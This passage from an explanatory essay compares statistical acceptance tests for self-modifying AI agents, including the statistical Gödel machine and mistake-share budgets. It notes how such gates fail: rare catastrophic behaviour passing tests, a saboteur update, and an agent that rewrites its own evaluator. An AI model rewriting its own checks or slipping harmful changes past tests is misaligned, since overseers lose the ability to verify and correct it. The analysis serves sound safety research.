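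In a second simulation, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken change from about 4% to 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that had no effect, and final scores were lower because the method rejected more good changes. Wu and colleagues also ran the method on an image classifier, where it accepted a change that raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and rejected the next one. They treat their earlier, longer learning experiments as exploratory because the records don't establish that the changes in those experiments passed valid tests.

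### Allowing a share of mistakes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a more lenient criterion. It limits the expected share of bad updates among those the system accepts, where a bad update lowers the true score by at least a set tolerance. Each acceptance lets later tests be less strict. If the system spreads a limit of 30% evenly over 30 rounds, the first test has a level of 1%. After nine acceptances the level can rise to 10%, because a mistake would then be one of ten accepted updates rather than the only one.

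They tested this method on three benchmarks with two language models. When the system accepted any update with a higher validation score, an average of 46% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on separate test data. With their method the figure was 2.8%. One version of the statistical Gödel machine never accepted an update, and another accepted only three across all runs. This isn't surprising with only 200 validation examples. Even using all of them in one test, the simple rule above would require an average gain of 0.19 at the 2.5% level.

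Limiting the share of mistakes makes sense when the system can undo them, but it is a poor criterion for permanent changes. A limit of 30% allows an average of three bad updates in every ten, and a single saboteur among them is enough to do lasting damage. Small losses can also add up, even if no single update counts as bad. Gao and colleagues tolerate a loss of up to 0.1 per update, so ten updates that each lose slightly less could together lower the score by almost 1. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work on medical software that studied this gradual decline and called it "bio-creep".

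The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, modifies its own code and uses empirical results, such as benchmark scores, to guide its search for better versions. This takes less computation than a strict test would, but it offers no guarantee, because no theorem bounds how often a higher score is just luck.

### What a passed test doesn't cover

The error probability of $5\times10^{-20}$ concerns only whether the average score improves, so it doesn't provide the near certainty that Yudkowsky wanted from proof. Suppose a successor scores 0.1 higher on average but does something disastrous once in a million uses. The chance of seeing any disaster in 13,400 trials is about 1.3%. Even if one occurs, it lowers the total score by at most 1, so the successor will probably still pass. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't limit rare catastrophic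 losses.

The examples must also resemble the situations that the successor will face, and the successor may change those situations. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) makes the test more cautious when the old version's scores drift over time. But according to Wu and colleagues, the combined procedure has not been proved safe.

The test, like the two gates of Wang and colleagues, is useless if the agent can rewrite it. The statistical Gödel machine keeps the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of the error budget outside the part the agent may modify, and requires a separate justification for any change to them.

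A test helps against traps only if the system can run the candidate without giving it lasting control. High-confidence policy improvement is a partial alternative, because it can estimate a new policy's performance from records of the old one. If the old policy took an action in 1% of cases and the new one would always take it, each record of that action counts 100 times. The estimate becomes very unreliable when the two policies behave very differently. If the old policy never took an action, there are no records of it to count, so an agent that has never handed over permanent control can't use this method to estimate what would happen if it did.
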